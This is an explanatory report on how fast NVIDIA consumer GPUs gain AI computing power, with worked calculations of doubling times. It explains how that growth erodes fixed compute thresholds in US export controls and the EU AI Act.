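# How fast consumer graphics cards gain AI computing power, and how long compute-based rules keep their meaning

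## What is being measured, and which rules depend on it

A graphics card produces the images on a computer's screen. Its main chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of simple calculations at once, and artificial intelligence (AI) needs enormous numbers of the same kind of calculation. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs, sells consumer cards to the public for gaming and personal use, and data-centre cards for the large facilities where companies train and run AI models. Both kinds have become many times faster at AI work since 2017.

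Governments have written fixed computing-power thresholds into law. The United States restricts exports of chips above a certain rated performance, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power appeals to regulators partly because chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. They also advise regulators to exempt small-scale computing and to review periodically which technologies are controlled. The exemption depends on these reviews, because a fixed threshold exempts small-scale computing only while small-scale hardware stays below it.

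Hardware can reach a limit sooner than the people who set it expected. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how US chip controls came to cover central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most of a computer's software. CSET's analysts inferred that officials either had not meant to cover CPUs or had not expected them to become fast enough to be covered for years.

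Estimating how long a given limit will keep its meaning requires knowing how fast consumer cards improve and how far a fixed legal number falls behind the hardware before someone revises it.

### Why AI runs on graphics cards

A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers called weights. It processes an input by repeatedly multiplying lists of numbers by these tables. Each small step of this work, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies an input number by a weight and adds the product to a running total.

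Multiplying one 4×4 table by another takes 64 such steps, since the result has 16 entries and each entry needs four. Multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by a table of k rows and n columns takes m × k × n steps. A model does other things as well, but the core of its work reduces to these multiplications (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

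Each entry in the result can be calculated independently of the others, so a chip can work on all of them at once. This suits a GPU, which has many simple cores, while a CPU has far fewer, more versatile ones. NVIDIA's flagship consumer card, the RTX 5090, has 21,760 cores. Recent NVIDIA chips also contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers in one instruction.

### Consumer cards and data-centre cards

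The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, a listing by the system builder Puget Systems, gives the card's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and chip, as 1,790 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for Rubin, its newest data-centre GPU, are 288 gigabytes and 22,000 gigabytes per second, or nine times the memory and about twelve times the bandwidth. Much of the gap comes from the type of memory. Consumer cards use GDDR, a cheaper kind developed for graphics, while Rubin uses high-bandwidth memory, which has a far wider connection to the chip.

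A model too big for one card's memory has to run across several, so the speed of the link between cards matters. Rubin GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, at up to 3,600 gigabytes per second each. The RTX 5090 has no NVLink, so several of them in one machine have to exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots, which are much slower.

Consumer cards used to be much cheaper than data-centre GPUs, but that advantage has shrunk. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* page. By 15 November 2026, the cheapest one at the retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Data-centre GPU prices are harder to determine because NVIDIA builds these GPUs into boards of eight and gives no price in its specifications. Del Sozzo and colleagues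 had to estimate the price of a single B300, a 2025 model, from that of the larger system, and arrived at almost five times the price of a top server CPU.

Permitted use also differs. NVIDIA does not license the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) for its consumer GeForce cards for "datacenter deployment". This restriction is contractual and does not change the calculations the chip can do.

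### Operations, speed and number formats

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (numbers a computer holds in a form like scientific notation). FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. People often confuse the two. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Datasheets usually write FLOP/s as FLOPS, or use TOPS (trillions of operations per second) when the numbers may be integers.

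Peak throughput is a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which can be calculated from its specifications without running a program. Each of the RTX 5090's 21,760 ordinary cores can do one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, which the industry counts as two operations, and the clock runs at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second. That gives 21,760 × 2 × 2.41 billion, or about 105 trillion operations per second. The hardware database entry in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists 104.8 trillion.

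Real programs fall short of peak throughput, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. They often fall short because memory supplies numbers too slowly. At 1,790 gigabytes per second, the RTX 5090 can fetch about 450 billion 32-bit numbers each second, so its ordinary cores stay busy only if the program does about 230 operations for every number it fetches. Multiplying two large tables can reach that ratio because each number is used in many products, but a task that uses each number once or twice leaves most of the chip idle.

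Speed also depends on the number format, which is how the chip stores each number. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats that use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Shorter formats are less precise, and an FP4 number can take at most 16 values. But shorter numbers use less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. HMC Tech lists the RTX 5090 at 104.8 trillion operations per second in FP32 and about 1,680 trillion in FP4.

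NVIDIA advertises the card at 3,352 "AI TOPS", twice the previous figure. This rating assumes sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring values are zero and the tensor cores skip them. A sparse figure counts the skipped operations as if the cores had performed them, whereas a dense figure assumes no skipping. The card's rated speeds therefore differ by up to a factor of 32, though each is correct under its own assumptions.

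Mixing dense and sparse figures can make an increase look like a decline. In its specifications for eight-GPU boards, NVIDIA lists 32 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit formats for the new Rubin board and 36 quadrillion for the older B200 board. The footnotes explain that the Rubin figure is dense and the B200 figure is sparse. The dense figure for the B200 board is 18 quadrillion, so the new board is almost 80% faster.

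### Total processing performance

US export officials needed a single number for chips that have many speeds. Their answer is total processing performance (TPP), which the Commerce Department defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The bureau uses the theoretical peak rate, which it assumes to be the highest the manufacturer claims, and accepts only dense figures. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. A related measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

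A chip that does 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, one of the limits in the 2023 rule. A chip that does 300 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. Its datasheet would show twice the speed, but the formula cancels the gain because each number is half as long. When manufacturers raise advertised speeds by adding shorter number formats, TPP will usually grow more slowly than those speeds.

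US chip controls still use TPP. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it would consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000.

### Chip limits and training-compute thresholds

The US export rule is a chip limit, which applies to a device based on its rated performance. The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP is a training-compute threshold, which applies to a model based on the total number of operations used to train it. In the car analogy, the chip limit corresponds to speed and the training-compute threshold to distance.

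As chips get faster, ordinary products gradually come under chip limits that officials wrote for exceptional products. Faster chips don't change the number of operations in a given training run, but they make the run quicker and cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a training-compute threshold.

A simple product connects the two quantities:

total operations = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

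For training in a 16-bit format, HMC Tech rates the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion dense operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one card does about 7 × 10^18 operations a day and would need nearly 3,800 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such cards would need 138 days if they could work together without losses. Cards twice as fast would do the same 10^25 operations in 69 days.

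There is no agreed standard for what counts toward the total. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

### Doubling time and drift

Hardly anyone argues that such numbers should stay fixed permanently. The same article recommends a mechanism for updating any training-compute threshold, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in January 2026 that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". How often they need to change can partly be calculated.

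If hardware improves by the same percentage every year, it has a constant doubling time, D. Performance that starts at P reaches P × 2^(t/D) after t years. Let T be the revision interval, the time between one setting of a legal limit and the next. Over that interval the hardware moves, relative to the limit, by the drift factor:

drift factor = 2^(T/D)

Some sources report an annual growth rate g instead of a doubling time D. The doubling time in years is D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). This formula assumes smooth growth, but consumer cards come out in generations, so the flagship's performance stays flat for a year or more and then jumps. Over short intervals, the launch dates can matter more than the trend.

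The dense FP16 throughput of NVIDIA's leading data-centre GPUs, for example, doubled every 1.43 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Consumer cards may well have a different rate. At the data-centre rate, with three years between revisions, the drift factor is 2^(3/1.43), or about 4.3. New chips would overtake a limit set at four times the performance of the best existing chip after two doublings, or 2.86 years, shortly before the next revision.

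For a training-compute threshold, the relevant doubling time is that of price-performance, or throughput per dollar. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 100 AI chips, found that the leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the hardware cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls by a factor of 2.2 in three years.

The answer is very sensitive to D, which is in the exponent, and D depends heavily on what one counts. Epoch AI also found that the raw number of operations per second rose by only about 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. At 20% a year, the doubling time is 3.8 years and the three-year drift factor is 1.7. The limit at four times the best chip would last more than seven and a half years.

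## How tensor cores and low-precision numbers raise the rated speed

Estimates of hardware growth differ partly because GPUs have changed in design as well as size. NVIDIA has built tensor cores into its GPUs since 2017 and has repeatedly added support for shorter numbers to those cores. Both changes raise the rated speed. But an operation on shorter numbers handles fewer bits, so some of the increase on a specification sheet adds less computing power than it appears to.

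### From one multiplication to sixty-four

An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. For each one, the chip has to fetch and decode an instruction, read three numbers (the two to multiply and the running total), do the arithmetic and write the result back. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) put the energy of a 16-bit multiply-accumulate at 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the energy of preparing it at 30 picojoules, for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process. On those figures, preparation takes about 95% of the energy.

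A tensor core does far more work per instruction. The first version, in NVIDIA's V100 data-centre GPU (NVIDIA, 2017), calculates D = A × B + C, where each letter stands for a 4×4 table of numbers. A and B hold FP16 numbers, while C and D hold the running totals in FP16 or FP32. The tensor core does all 64 multiply-accumulates in one cycle.

The tensor core also reads fewer numbers. Sixty-four separate multiply-accumulates would read 192 numbers, three for each. The tensor core reads only the 48 in A, B and C, because it uses every entry of A and B four times. Dally put the arithmetic of a 16-bit tensor instruction at 110 picojoules and its preparation at the same 30, which cuts preparation to about a fifth of the total.

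The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles per second. That gives 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion operations per second, compared with 15.7 trillion in FP32 on its 5,120 ordinary cores. This eightfold gain applies only to multiplying tables, because everything else in a program still runs on the ordinary cores.

### Why half the bits means about twice the speed

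Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so numbers twice as long need four times as many small products. The size of a multiplier circuit grows in roughly the same way. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an FP16 number has 11, so an FP32 multiplier should be about (24/11)², or 4.8, times as large as an FP16 one. In Dally's table of circuit sizes it is 4.7 times as large, at 7,700 square micrometres compared with 1,640. The difference is smaller for adders, at a factor of about three.

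Halving the bits usually doubles the rated speed, though the multipliers alone would suggest more than triple, most likely because the chip also has to deliver numbers to the multipliers. A connection that carries 32 bits per cycle can deliver one FP32 number, two FP16 numbers or four 8-bit ones. Reading 32 bits from main memory also takes far more energy (640 picojoules in the same table) than multiplying two FP32 numbers (3.7 picojoules). *The NVIDIA Turing GPU Architecture Deep Dive* (Oh, 2018) reports that NVIDIA had to add new data paths when it added 8-bit and 4-bit integers to its tensor cores in 2018, and that the 8-bit format ran at twice the FP16 rate and the 4-bit format at four times.

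The factor of two is a design choice, though, and NVIDIA departed from it with Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre GPU whose FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. According to NVIDIA, the chip does 15 quadrillion dense FP4 operations per second, compared with 10 quadrillion for the original Blackwell.

### Five generations of gaming cards

Tensor cores reached consumer cards in 2018, a year after they appeared in the V100. The table gives the rated speed of one leading card from each generation, in trillions of dense operations per second. The figures come from NVIDIA's architecture papers. Those in the FP16 column are for calculations that also keep their running totals in FP16.

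| Card | Year | New in the tensor cores | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, tensor cores | 8-bit, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | (no tensor cores) | 11.3 | – | – |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | FP16, INT8, INT4 | 14.2 | 113.8 | 227.7 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | sparsity | 35.6 | 142.3 | 284.7 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | FP8 | 82.6 | 330.3 | 660.6 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | FP4 | 104.8 | 419 | 838 |

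On the RTX 2080 Ti, shorter numbers double the rated speed, and tensor cores then quadruple it. The card's ordinary cores do 28.5 trillion operations per second in FP16, twice their FP32 rate, and its tensor cores do four times as many as that.

NVIDIA groups cores into units called streaming multiprocessors, and the number of FP16 operations each unit's tensor cores can do per clock cycle has not risen since then. In the RTX 2080 Ti, each unit has eight tensor cores doing 64 FP16 multiply-accumulates per cycle, or 512 in all. In the three later cards, each unit has four tensor cores, and dividing the rated speeds by the core counts and clock rates gives 128 per core, again 512 in all. The rise from 113.8 to 419 trillion operations per second, a factor of 3.7, comes entirely from having more units (170 instead of 68) and a faster clock (2.41 billion cycles per second instead of 1.64 billion).

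The advertised speeds rose much more. NVIDIA quoted 113.8 trillion operations per second for the RTX 2080 Ti and 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090, about 29 times as many. More units and a faster clock account for a factor of 3.7, the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers for a factor of four, and sparsity for a factor of two. Even the factor of four is open to question, since the RTX 2080 Ti could already do 455 trillion operations per second on 4-bit integers, and comparing the two cards at 4 bits without sparsity also gives a factor of 3.7.

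The RTX 3090 added support for sparsity. To use it, a developer first sets the two least important weights in each group of four to zero. The card then stores only the other two weights and their positions, and the tensor core selects the matching inputs. A model whose weights don't follow this pattern gets no speedup, however many zeros it contains.

### Where the thousandfold gain came from

NVIDIA likes to say that its GPUs became a thousand times faster at AI in ten years. The claim is about inference, which means running a finished model, on a single chip. Dally's chart starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He split the gain into four factors:

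- number formats, about 16
- complex instructions, including those for tensor cores, about 12.5
- manufacturing process, from 28 to 5 nanometres, about 2.5
- sparsity, about 2

These factors multiply to 1,000. The manufacturing process contributes only a small share of that gain, although a generation ago, Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, engineers could essentially rely on smaller and faster chips.

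The chart's axis shows 8-bit integer operations, but the first figure is for FP32 and the last is a sparse 8-bit figure. Without the factors for number formats and sparsity, the gain is about 31-fold. The split between number formats and complex instructions is also somewhat arbitrary. The factor of 16 for number formats comes from applying the square rule to numbers a quarter as long, but the H100's tensor cores are only about four times faster with 8-bit integers than with TF32, the format they use in place of FP32. Going by rated speeds, one could credit number formats with a factor of 4 and complex instructions with 50. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats at all, saying it inflates the estimate of progress to nearly double their own.

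Dally has since claimed a larger gain. A summary of his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) reports a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years and lists 4-bit numbers and packaging several chips together among the causes.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) uses a simpler method, comparing each chip's speed in different formats with its own FP32 speed. It estimates from limited data that moving from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores gave a roughly tenfold gain. On average, chips ran at about 5 times their FP32 speed in TF32, 8 times in FP16, 13 times in INT8 and 18 times in INT4. The researchers caution against attributing the whole gain to shorter numbers, because the same chips also gained matrix instructions, data compression and leaner buffers, and the H100's designers probably optimised it for these formats.

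The gain is usually smaller on gaming cards. The RTX 5090 does four times as many operations per second in FP16 as in FP32, and eight times as many in INT8, but only twice as many in the mode that matters most for training. Gaming cards have many ordinary FP32 cores for graphics, so their tensor cores raise the speed by a smaller factor. Multiplying a gaming card's FP32 speed by ten therefore gives far too high an estimate of its AI speed.

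### Working down from 3,352

NVIDIA's product page for the RTX 5090 gives the advertised figure without naming the number format or mentioning sparsity. The architecture paper from NVIDIA supplies both:

| What the figure counts | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| FP4, sparse (the advertised figure) | 3,352 |
| FP4, dense | 1,676 |
| FP8, dense, totals in FP16 | 838 |
| FP8, dense, totals in FP32 | 419 |
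| FP16, dense, totals in FP16 | 419 |
| FP16, dense, totals in FP32 | 209.5 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 104.8 |

The second line matches the card's hardware specifications. The card has 680 tensor cores, each doing 512 FP4 multiply-accumulates per cycle at 2.407 billion cycles per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the total is 680 × 512 × 2 × 2.407 billion, or 1,676 trillion operations per second.

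The format of the running total is the easiest of these traps to miss. A tensor core adds up long series of products, and a total in FP16 loses small contributions as it grows. Above 2,048 the format can only represent even numbers, so a program that keeps adding 1 to an FP16 total gets stuck at 2,048. Training therefore normally keeps its totals in FP32, and in that mode gaming cards run at half speed, although their chips are capable of more. NVIDIA rates the RTX 2080 Ti at 113.8 trillion operations per second with FP16 totals and 56.9 trillion with FP32 totals, but it rates the Quadro RTX 6000, a professional card with the same chip design, at 130.5 trillion with either. The restriction looks like a way to separate the two product lines.

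The RTX 5090 reaches its full FP4 rating of 1,676 trillion operations per second even when it keeps totals in FP32, whereas its FP8 speed is halved with FP32 totals. A program that needs FP32 totals therefore gets four times the rated speed by moving from FP8 to FP4, instead of the doubling that halving the bits normally gives.

A speed quoted without its conditions can mean several things. On this card, 1,676 is both the dense FP4 rate and the sparse FP8 rate, and 419 is the rate for three different settings, including sparse FP16 with totals in FP32. All the figures assume the boost clock, the highest speed the card is rated for. At the base clock of 2.01 billion cycles per second, they would all be about 17% lower.

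Such differences can change how much a new generation appears to improve. The RTX 5090's rating of 3,352 trillion operations per second in sparse FP4 is about 2.5 times the RTX 4090's 1,321 trillion in sparse FP8. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compares both cards in FP8 and finds an increase of 27%. The RTX 5090 has a third more streaming multiprocessors and a slightly slower clock.

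### What a 4-bit operation is worth

An FP4 number has a plus or minus sign and one of only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The format would be useless for most tables of weights without scale factors, which the chip also stores. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the format, each block of 16 neighbouring numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole table has one more in FP32.

Suppose the largest number in a group of 16 is 0.9. The scale factor is then 0.15, since 0.9 divided by 0.15 is 6, the largest FP4 value. A weight of 0.4 becomes 2.67, which rounds to 3 and later converts back to 0.45. A weight of 0.03 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so an NVFP4 number takes about 4.5 bits.

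Finished models tolerate shorter numbers surprisingly well. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two of NVIDIA's language models, compares 16-bit and NVFP4 versions of the same model. In one comparison, both versions solve 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The NVFP4 version drops from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but gains 1.9 points on GDPval, a test of office work. Shorter numbers can't have made the model better at office work, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

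Measured speed can rise less than rated speed. NVIDIA reports that the image generator FLUX.dev takes 15 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 in FP16 and just over five seconds on an RTX 5090 in FP4. That is almost three times as fast, but the dense rated speed is five times as high, or ten times if the RTX 4090 keeps its totals in FP32.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Training is harder with low-precision numbers because it makes a huge number of tiny corrections to the weights, and rounding can erase them or bias them all in the same direction. FP8 is still precise enough to train with. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes FP8 training as widely adopted and uses it as the baseline for judging FP4.

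In that experiment NVIDIA's researchers trained two versions of a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights), one in FP8 and the other mostly in NVFP4. Each version trained on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The NVFP4 version's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, stayed within 1% of the FP8 version's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the two versions scored 62.58% and 62.62%. The NVFP4 version scored about three points higher on one mathematics test and about three points lower on each of two coding tests.

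The researchers kept 16% of the linear layers, which do the big multiplications, in BF16, a 16-bit format with the range of FP32. Training failed when they put every linear layer in FP4. They also kept the master copy of the weights in FP32 and needed several tricks to control rounding errors. One is stochastic rounding, which turns 2.25 into 3 a quarter of the time and into 2 otherwise, so that the errors cancel out on average.

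Results have improved since. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that better treatment of unusually large values cut the loss gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59% on a small model. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best features of earlier methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The gap was under 1.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and under 0.81% for the 30-billion-parameter model. They still had to keep the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When they put the whole 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training looked fine for more than 300 billion tokens and then broke down.

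The largest test so far is NVIDIA's own *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). At three points in the FP4 training run, NVIDIA copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This is encouraging, but each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in FP4, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have reached an even lower loss.

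Loss falls slowly late in training, so closing even a 1% gap takes much more training. NVIDIA's 2025 experiments allow a rough estimate of how much more. They compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, another 4-bit format, which has coarser scale factors but runs at the same rated speed on the same chips. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the final loss was about 1.5% above BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so closing a gap of about one percentage point took about a third more training.

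At that rate, the 1.2% gap that Agrusa and colleagues found on a similar model would take about 45% more training to close. The layers left in BF16 also slow training. If FP4 runs four times as fast as BF16 and 15% of the work stays in BF16, the whole job runs 1 / (0.85/4 + 0.15), or about 2.8, times as fast. Dividing by 1.45 for the extra training reduces the gain to about 1.9 times, compared with the 4 times listed on the specification sheet.

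So for training, an FP4 operation is worth perhaps half a BF16 one. This estimate is crude because it assumes the trade-off between loss and tokens holds for smaller gaps, and it ignores the parts of the model outside the linear layers, which also stay in longer formats. FP4 would do better if judged by test scores instead of loss.

### How many halvings are left

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each doubled the rated speed, together they would raise it fourfold.

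Researchers disagree about how short the numbers used in training should be. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) treats a model with shorter numbers as if it had fewer parameters. Its experiments, on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, suggest that 16 bits may be more than training needs, but that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger to compensate. *Quartet* (2025) also uses an effective parameter count and concludes that FP4 might have been the best choice for training models like Llama 3, an open model from Meta. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training down to 1 bit, with 4 bits slightly better than 3 and clearly better than anything longer.

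Some studies disagree and favour as little as 1.58 bits, which is enough to store −1, 0 or 1. *ParetoQ* (2025) contrasts these with the findings for 4 to 6 bits and argues that better methods of rounding and training can refine the earlier conclusions. According to *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025), adding training data at low precision eventually makes a model worse. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model showed no such decline after 10 trillion tokens, though it had its BF16 layers to help.

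Much of the evidence for very short numbers comes from small models and short runs. The largest model behind QuEST's scaling law had 800 million parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues trained an all-FP4 model that showed no obvious problems at 80 billion tokens but broke down later. They also found that the ranking of training methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often led at first.

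The hardware gains would shrink too. With NVFP4's scale factors, a 2-bit number would take up 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number would take up 1.5. The running totals would still need many bits, and in Dally's table an FP32 adder is already more than twice the size of an FP16 multiplier. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter numbers can continue.

Dally also proposes sparser models and logarithmic numbers, which space the available values more nearly in proportion to their size. With 4 bits, logarithmic numbers cut the worst rounding error from 33% for integers to 9%. This would make 4-bit operations more useful without raising the rated speed. Gains in rated speed in a fixed format would still depend on more circuits and faster clocks, which together raised the rated speed of gaming cards by a factor of 3.7 between 2018 and 2025.

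## How to measure the growth rate

Between September 2018 and January 2025, the rated FP16 speed of NVIDIA's flagship gaming card rose by a factor of 3.7, doubling every 3.4 years. Starting one card earlier, in March 2017, and using TPP instead gives a doubling time of 1.9 years. Published estimates of the doubling time for AI hardware range from 0.8 to 2.3 years. Most of the disagreement comes from analysts' choices, such as which card to start from and which measure of performance to use.

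### The procedure

The analyst chooses a set of cards and compares their dense speed figures in a single number format. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of speed against release date and converts the slope into a doubling time with a range of uncertainty.

The right set of cards depends on the question. For a chip limit, it is the flagships, because each generation's flagship reaches the limit first. Estimating how much computing power households own would require ordinary cards too, weighted by sales. Using only NVIDIA's cards is a tolerable simplification, since the company has over 80% of the desktop GPU market, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Ready-made datasets can select cards by criteria that don't suit the question. Epoch AI's current database of more than 180 AI chips includes a GPU if someone trained a notable model on it or a major cloud company rents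 it out for AI work. Few gaming cards qualify, and those that do are unlikely to be typical.

Even the term "flagship" is ambiguous. NVIDIA released the RTX 3090 Ti, about 12% faster than the RTX 3090, in March 2022, only half a year before the generation ended. The series below uses the card that was NVIDIA's top gaming model for most of each generation and excludes the more expensive Titan cards.

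The number format has to be the same for every card. FP32 gives the longest history, but FP16 on tensor cores is a better measure of AI computing power because AI programs now do most of their work on those cores. TPP is the natural measure for export limits, and it usually doesn't rise when NVIDIA adds a shorter format. Sparse figures must be halved first, or performance would appear to double in 2020 just because NVIDIA introduced sparsity.

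The choice of release date and clock speed matters less. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gives the RTX 5090's release date as 30 January 2025. NVIDIA had announced the card a few weeks earlier, but that difference hardly changes a trend over eight years. NVIDIA's rated computing speeds assume the boost clock. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) uses base clocks for its 1,929 GPUs because a chip can't run at its boost clock continuously, although the two clock speeds it quotes as examples, for the GTX 980 and GTX 1080, are boost clocks. The gap between the two clocks has widened from about 6% on the GTX 1080 Ti to 17% on the RTX 5090, so using base clocks gives slightly slower growth and makes the doubling time for these two cards about a month longer.

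The last two steps are a standard regression. With t for the release date in years and y for the base-2 logarithm of speed, the line is

y = a + b × t

where b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b. The best-fitting slope is

b = Σ(t − mean t)(y − mean y) / Σ(t − mean t)²

Dividing the last card by the first would be simpler, but it throws away every card in between.

### Five flagships

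The speeds in this table are in trillions of dense operations per second, from NVIDIA's architecture papers.

| Card | On sale | FP32, ordinary cores | FP16, tensor cores | TPP | TPP gain over previous card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11.3 | – | 363 | – |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 14.2 | 113.8 | 1,821 | 5.0× |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 35.6 | 142.3 | 2,277 | 1.25× |
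| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 82.6 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 2.3× |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 104.8 | 419 | 6,704 | 1.27× |

The GTX 1080 Ti has no tensor cores, so its TPP is its FP32 speed (11.34 before rounding) times 32. For the other four cards, TPP is the FP16 speed times 16, so FP16 speed and TPP grow at the same rate from 2018 onwards. Using FP32 totals instead of FP16 totals doesn't change that growth rate, because NVIDIA halves the speed with FP32 totals on all four cards. On the RTX 5090, the 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same TPP of 6,704, because each halving of the bits exactly doubles the speed.

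For TPP on all five cards, the two sums in the slope formula are 19.33 and 39.49. The slope is 0.489 doublings per year, which gives a doubling time of 2.04 years, a little longer than the 1.9 years calculated from the first and last cards alone.

The uncertainty comes from how far the cards lie from the line. If e is each card's distance from it, measured in doublings, and n is the number of cards, the standard error of the slope is

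√(Σe² / (n − 2)) / √Σ(t − mean t)²

which comes to 0.115 here. With five cards, a 90% range extends 2.35 standard errors either way, so the slope lies between 0.22 and 0.76 doublings per year. The doubling time is then anywhere from 1.3 to 4.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a common approximation, the delta method, which gives a range of equal length on both sides of the doubling time. It works well on large samples, but on these five cards it would give 0.9 to 3.2 years and hide most of the risk that growth is slow.

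The same calculation for each measure gives these doubling times in years, with 90% ranges:

| Measure | All five cards | Four cards since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 2.2 (1.7–3.1) | 2.2 (1.4–4.9) |
| FP16, with FP32 standing in for the first card | 1.7 (1.0–5.8) | 3.1 (2.0–6.9) |
| TPP | 2.0 (1.3–4.6) | 3.1 (2.0–6.9) |

Since 2018, the FP32 speed of gaming cards has grown faster than the FP16 tensor-core speed that AI programs mostly depend on. With the RTX 3090, NVIDIA doubled the number of FP32 cores in each streaming multiprocessor but kept the number of FP16 tensor-core operations per multiprocessor the same. Using FP32 to track AI performance since 2018 therefore overstates its growth by a factor of two.

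The middle row uses the GTX 1080 Ti's FP32 speed in place of FP16 because the card has no fast 16-bit mode, so it can't process 16-bit numbers any faster than 32-bit ones. TPP counts the extra bits and FP16 speed doesn't, so the jump to the next card is twice as large in FP16. This difference in how one card is counted changes the five-card result from 2.0 to 1.7 years.

### Why the same cards give two answers

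TPP doubled 4.2 times between the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 5090. Of those doublings, 2.3 came in the first 18 months, when NVIDIA added tensor cores, and the other 1.9 took more than six years.

A single straight line can't describe both periods. The GTX 1080 Ti is 42% below the five-card line, the next three cards are above it (the RTX 2080 Ti by 71%, the other two by 9% and 26%), and the RTX 5090 is 27% below. Random scatter would not usually be low at both ends and high in the middle. This suggests that the slope is too steep for the recent cards, and that the fit spreads a single jump over eight years.

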